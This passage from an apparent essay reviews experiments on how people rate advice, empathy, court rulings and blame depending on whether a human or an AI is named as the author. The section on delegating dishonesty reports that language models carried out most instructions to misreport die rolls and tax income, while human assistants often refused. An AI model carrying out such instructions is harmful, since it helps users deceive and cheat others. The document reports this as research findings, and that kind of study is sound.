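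A more recent American experiment also found a preference for humans. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, told 1,502 adults that some advice came from a licensed nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. On a five-point scale of credibility, the human nurse's advice scored 3.53, the AI nurse's 3.13 and ChatGPT's 3.21. The content of the advice mattered about as much. Advice that matched common sense scored 3.46, while accurate but surprising advice scored 3.12, whoever the supposed author was. That gap grew to 0.48 points for a patient with chest pain, where the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux instead of going to the emergency room.

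The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't say where the advice came from. This makes sense in a test of the label, but patients who skim their messages may notice the author less than these participants did. People who distrusted doctors tended to think the AI nurse more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18) and didn't extend to ChatGPT. A professional licence may do little to make these people trust advice.

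*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports the main contrary result. In the first experiment, 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a break-up. People had written half of the 100 texts and GPT-4 the other half. The researchers labelled texts as human or AI, or left them unlabelled, regardless of who had written them. Readers rated GPT-4's advice 0.41 standard deviations better than the human advice. The label had no statistically significant effect on their ratings of quality or empathy.

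A non-significant effect can still be real, and these averages differed in the usual direction. GPT-4's texts scored 4.13 for quality under the human label and 3.91 under the AI label, a gap of about 0.23 standard deviations, which is close to what Reis and colleagues found. The gap for the human texts was about half that. Festor and colleagues used a strict threshold for significance and discarded 288 of their 931 participants for misremembering the instructions. They had also picked the texts that earlier readers found most human, so some participants may have doubted the AI label. The experiment is good evidence that better writing can outweigh the label, but not that the label has no effect.

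### The same sympathy from a person or a machine

The effect of the label is easier to see when people receive the message themselves. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and received a sympathetic reply. An AI wrote every reply, but half the participants thought another participant had written theirs. This half rated the replies 0.34 standard deviations more empathetic than the other half did. Across the experiments, participants who suspected that the "human" author had used AI also rated the reply lower.

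In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated the first experiment as a class project at Stanford, with 272 people and a newer model. Both groups rated the replies highly, at about 9.2 out of 10 under the human label and 8.5 under the AI label. The difference was 0.47 standard deviations, a little larger than in the original.

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label mattered for replies that expressed shared feeling or concern, but hardly mattered for those that showed an understanding of the participant's feelings. Many participants chose to wait for a person's reply when they could have had an AI's at once. Some waited even when the person would only read what they had written and not answer.

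It would be unfair to call all of this prejudice, because listeners have a reason to value sympathy less when they learn that nobody feels it. "I'm so sorry, that must have been awful" tells the listener something about the speaker, and if nobody is sorry, the words are hollow in the way that Austin's insincere promise is. The truth of "You have diabetic eye disease" depends on the patient's retina, not on its author's feelings. Results about sympathy are therefore a poor guide to how people should or will treat a diagnosis, except where a doctor is also comforting the patient.

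*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) seems to contradict Rubin and colleagues. Its 556 participants preferred an AI's replies to those of people, including trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written which. But the replies differed in text as well as author, so the AI may have written better ones. The participants were also reading about other people's troubles. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, a 2026 paper, reports that the two preferences can coexist.

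Studies that let readers guess the author are harder to interpret. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians did no better than chance at telling experts' answers from an AI's, but they gave higher ratings to answers they believed an expert had written. The belief may have raised the ratings, or the clinicians may have liked an answer first and then concluded that an expert wrote it. Assigning the labels at random, as Rubin and colleagues did, rules out the second explanation.

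### Human and robot judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked Americans how fair they found a ruling made by either a human or an algorithm. Each participant read about one case, which a man named John Smith always lost. He failed to get a refund for a $2,500 camera, had to stay in jail until his trial on a drug charge, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers also varied whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could work out how much each factor had counted in the ruling.

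Among 1,710 people in the first experiment, the algorithm's procedure scored 0.47 points lower for fairness on a seven-point scale. The gap was much the same for the camera as for the manslaughter sentence, although one might expect people to object more to a machine that sends someone to prison. A second experiment used only the bail case, with 5,086 people, and found a gap of 0.58 points. A hearing raised the scores of both kinds of judge:

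| Average fairness, bail case | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |

For the algorithm, the "hearing" meant speaking to a computer that transcribed John's words. People still thought the algorithm was fairer with this hearing than without one, though less fair than a human judge who did not let John speak. Being able to follow the decision step by step raised fairness ratings about as much as a hearing did. If the two gains add up, an algorithm that offers both scores about 4.4, the same as a human judge who offers neither.

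Chen and colleagues conclude that better procedures can offset the fairness gap. This is true if the algorithm is compared with a rushed human court that explains nothing. But a human judge who held a hearing and gave a clear decision would gain just as much, so the gap would remain.

The researchers described both judges as highly accurate, in nearly the same words. They also asked participants how often each would be right. An exploratory analysis suggested that people found the algorithm less fair mainly because they thought it less accurate and less thorough, and less because they thought it wouldn't understand John or let him have his say. If so, a good track record could eventually close much of the gap in perceived fairness. The analysis can't establish this, because someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may rate it low on both fairness and accuracy. The experiments date from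 2020 and 2021, before most participants could have talked to a capable chatbot.

Putting a person in charge has a larger effect than a hearing. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, added a third kind of judge, a human who consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. In two experiments with 7,651 people, this arrangement eliminated the fairness gap between human and AI judges. According to NJB's seminar notice, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, some participants read about a judge who reviewed the case thoroughly and others about one who reviewed it briefly. The brief review was also effective. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that participants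 rated decisions by a human with an AI similarly to decisions by a human alone.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token supervision makes a bad algorithm look legitimate. Insurers whose doctors sign refusals in bulk could benefit from the same reaction. People may react this way because they care more about who has the authority to decide than about how carefully that person reviews the case, or because they overestimate how much a person can check in a brief review. The difference matters because people who only overestimated the review might change their minds on learning that it took 1.2 seconds.

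Adding a human partner improved people's view of the algorithm in court but not in the medical experiments, and the way the partnership was described may explain why. The judge consulted a program and then decided, whereas one version of the medical label described a chatbot whose replies a doctor had revised. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted the combination more after being assured that humans would remain in charge. But the difference in descriptions doesn't explain why people rated a doctor lower for using AI on her paperwork.

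### Blame for a missed diagnosis

Mock-juror studies keep the mistake and injury the same and change what an AI had found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered two lawsuits against radiologists who had overlooked an abnormality, in one case bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI had spotted the abnormality than if no AI had been involved. Penn State reports that in a later study its researchers worked on, jurors were more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality than when it had caught it.

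Jurors judged the radiologist less harshly if they learned how often the AI was wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. This is reasonable. If a program flags 100 scans and 80 of the flags are false alarms, a radiologist who dismisses a flag will usually be right, but a jury in a malpractice case sees only a flag that was correct. Without the error rate, jurors may assume that any competent doctor would have acted on the flag.

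A 2026 follow-up gave nearly 300 mock jurors the case of the missed brain bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes two versions. In one, the AI flagged the scan before the radiologist reviewed it and called it normal. In the other, she read the scan before seeing the AI's result and then looked again. Jurors were less inclined to hold her liable in the second version, although she had missed the bleed twice. Kempt and Nagel recommended this second order to keep the doctor's opinion independent, and it also seems to persuade jurors that the doctor took care. AJMC (2026) notes that the result may not predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether reading twice helps a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

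These experiments change more than a label, because a doctor who overrides a correct warning has acted differently from one who never received it. But they show that blame can vary greatly even when the doctor's error, her licence and the patient's injury are the same. Jurors apparently use the AI's finding as evidence of how careful she was.

### Outrage at a biased employer

People react less strongly when a machine does something wrong than when a person does. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues asked people about companies that discriminated against women in hiring. Participants were less outraged if an algorithm had discriminated than if a person had, and less likely to find the company legally liable. Gaskell, in *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*, reports that the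 research included eight experiments with over 3,900 people in Canada, Norway and the United States. The company also got less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality.

The researchers' explanation is that people don't think an algorithm can be motivated by prejudice. In support of this, participants were more outraged when told that male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the algorithm. Knowing about AI in general made no such difference, as Norwegian technology workers who said they knew a lot about it were still less outraged by the algorithm.

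A manager who rejects a woman because of her sex insults her as well as denying her a job. If a program rejects her, she still loses the job, but it's less clear that anyone has insulted her. It makes sense for people to be less outraged in that case, but holding the company less liable is harder to defend, since it chose the program and could have tested it. Participants may have concluded that nobody was accountable because nobody intended the discrimination, which doesn't follow. However, the experiments measured opinions about fictional companies, whereas a judge would instruct real jurors on the law, which doesn't always require a prejudiced motive.

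### Handing a dishonest task to a machine

The instrumental view assumes that people behave better when they have to answer for what they do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested what happens when they can pass the act to a machine. Their participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six. Some reported the rolls in person. Others had a program do it, and gave it instructions in one of three ways. The proportions who stayed honest were nearly the same in two experiments, one with 597 people and one with 801:

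| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| By giving the program a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions let people profit from a lie without having to state it explicitly. Someone who turns the dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when the die shows a one". The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions, but the answers showed no clear pattern, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

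The 15% figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the researchers counted any setting other than full accuracy, even one notch away, as at least partial cheating. The stakes were also tiny, since the true rolls were worth 35 cents and the most anyone could earn was 60.

To test whether people cheat more because the assistant is a machine, the researchers had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of assistant. In a similar experiment on tax, participants asked human assistants to declare 85.0% of their income on average and machines 82.9%, a small but statistically reliable difference. The researchers did not offer the dial to participants with human assistants, so a manager who tells employees to "maximize profit" might well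 get the same result as the dial.

The human assistants carried out only about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. These models were from 2023 and 2024, and adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instructions stopped most of the cheating. Still, the human assistants' refusals were a safeguard that nobody had designed. A junior employee who has to sign a false report may refuse, and a firm that replaces her with software loses that safeguard unless someone builds it in.

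For the instrumental view, this suggests that making someone liable for a program's results may not be enough to keep them honest. It may also matter how specifically they have to say what the program should do. Digital Diagnostics had to state which level of disease its program should detect and how many cases it would miss. An executive who only asks for a program that "controls costs" can more easily tell herself that she never chose to deny anyone treatment.

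### What a label effect can show

Most of these experiments show that readers can respond differently to identical words when the named author changes. They don't by themselves show why, because a reader who is told that a doctor wrote something learns several things at once: that the author is probably competent, took some trouble over the case, could lose her licence, and may care what happens to the patient.

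The effect could also fade as people get used to AI, though there is little sign of this so far. Landrum and colleagues found a clear gap in data collected in July 2025, and Zhao's replication found one later that year. In Landrum's experiment, people with more experience of AI thought better of every source, including the human nurse, so the gap didn't shrink noticeably. But people who like chatbots tend to use them more, so comparing users with non-users at one moment is weak evidence of how use changes opinions. Researchers would have to follow the same people for several years to measure that.

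An experiment could separate accountability from accuracy more directly. Every participant would imagine receiving the finding "You have diabetic eye disease" and being told that nine out of ten such findings are right. Half would learn that the finding came from an ophthalmologist at a distant reading centre, and half that it came from a program. Within each half, some would learn that a named doctor will explain the finding if asked and must correct it if it is wrong, while the rest would learn that nobody will do either. A fund would compensate for errors in every group, so that only answerability varied within each half. Participants would also need to know that the nine-out-of-ten figure came from patients under the same arrangement as theirs, since they could otherwise reasonably assume that a named doctor makes the finding more accurate.

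The researchers would then ask how likely the finding is to be right, whether the participant would accept treatment, and whether anyone has diagnosed her. The answers would point to different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| People think the program's finding less likely to be right | They don't believe the stated accuracy |
| A named doctor raises the estimated chance that the finding is right | They treat accountability as a sign of accuracy |
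| A named doctor makes people readier to accept treatment, but leaves the estimate unchanged | They value accountability for some other reason |
| People prefer the ophthalmologist even when the estimates and the accountability are equal | Something else matters, such as habit or a wish for human contact |

The first question is essential because Chen and colleagues described their human and robot judges as equally accurate, and participants evidently didn't believe it. The experiment would also need about 1,050 people in each of the four groups to have a 90% chance of detecting that a named doctor helps the program 0.2 standard deviations more than it helps the ophthalmologist.

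Earlier experiments have used parts of this design. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* comes closest because it held the stated accuracy roughly constant, but it didn't vary whether anyone would answer for the ruling. The later experiments on judges varied how carefully the human looked, and the radiology experiments varied what jurors knew about the AI's errors.

Even a clear result wouldn't settle whether the program's output is a diagnosis. Rubin's participants wrongly thought that a person had sympathised with them, so people can respond to an act that nobody has performed. And even if patients came to trust a program exactly as they trust doctors, a benefits office could still reject its findings until someone changed the rules. Public attitudes may lead to such a change, since institutional facts depend on recognition, but an average rating on a seven-point scale isn't that kind of recognition.

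This evidence could count against the instrumental view of accountability more easily than against the constitutive view. The instrumental view is about accountability's effects, so it would be hard to defend if accountability made nobody more careful. The constitutive view is about what judging is, so its defenders can reply that people who don't care who made a judgment are overlooking something. This reply is weaker if they also rely on what we ordinarily call a judgment. Surveys of ordinary speakers would then be relevant, but participants would need to be asked whether anyone has diagnosed the patient, not how reliable or empathetic the advice seemed.
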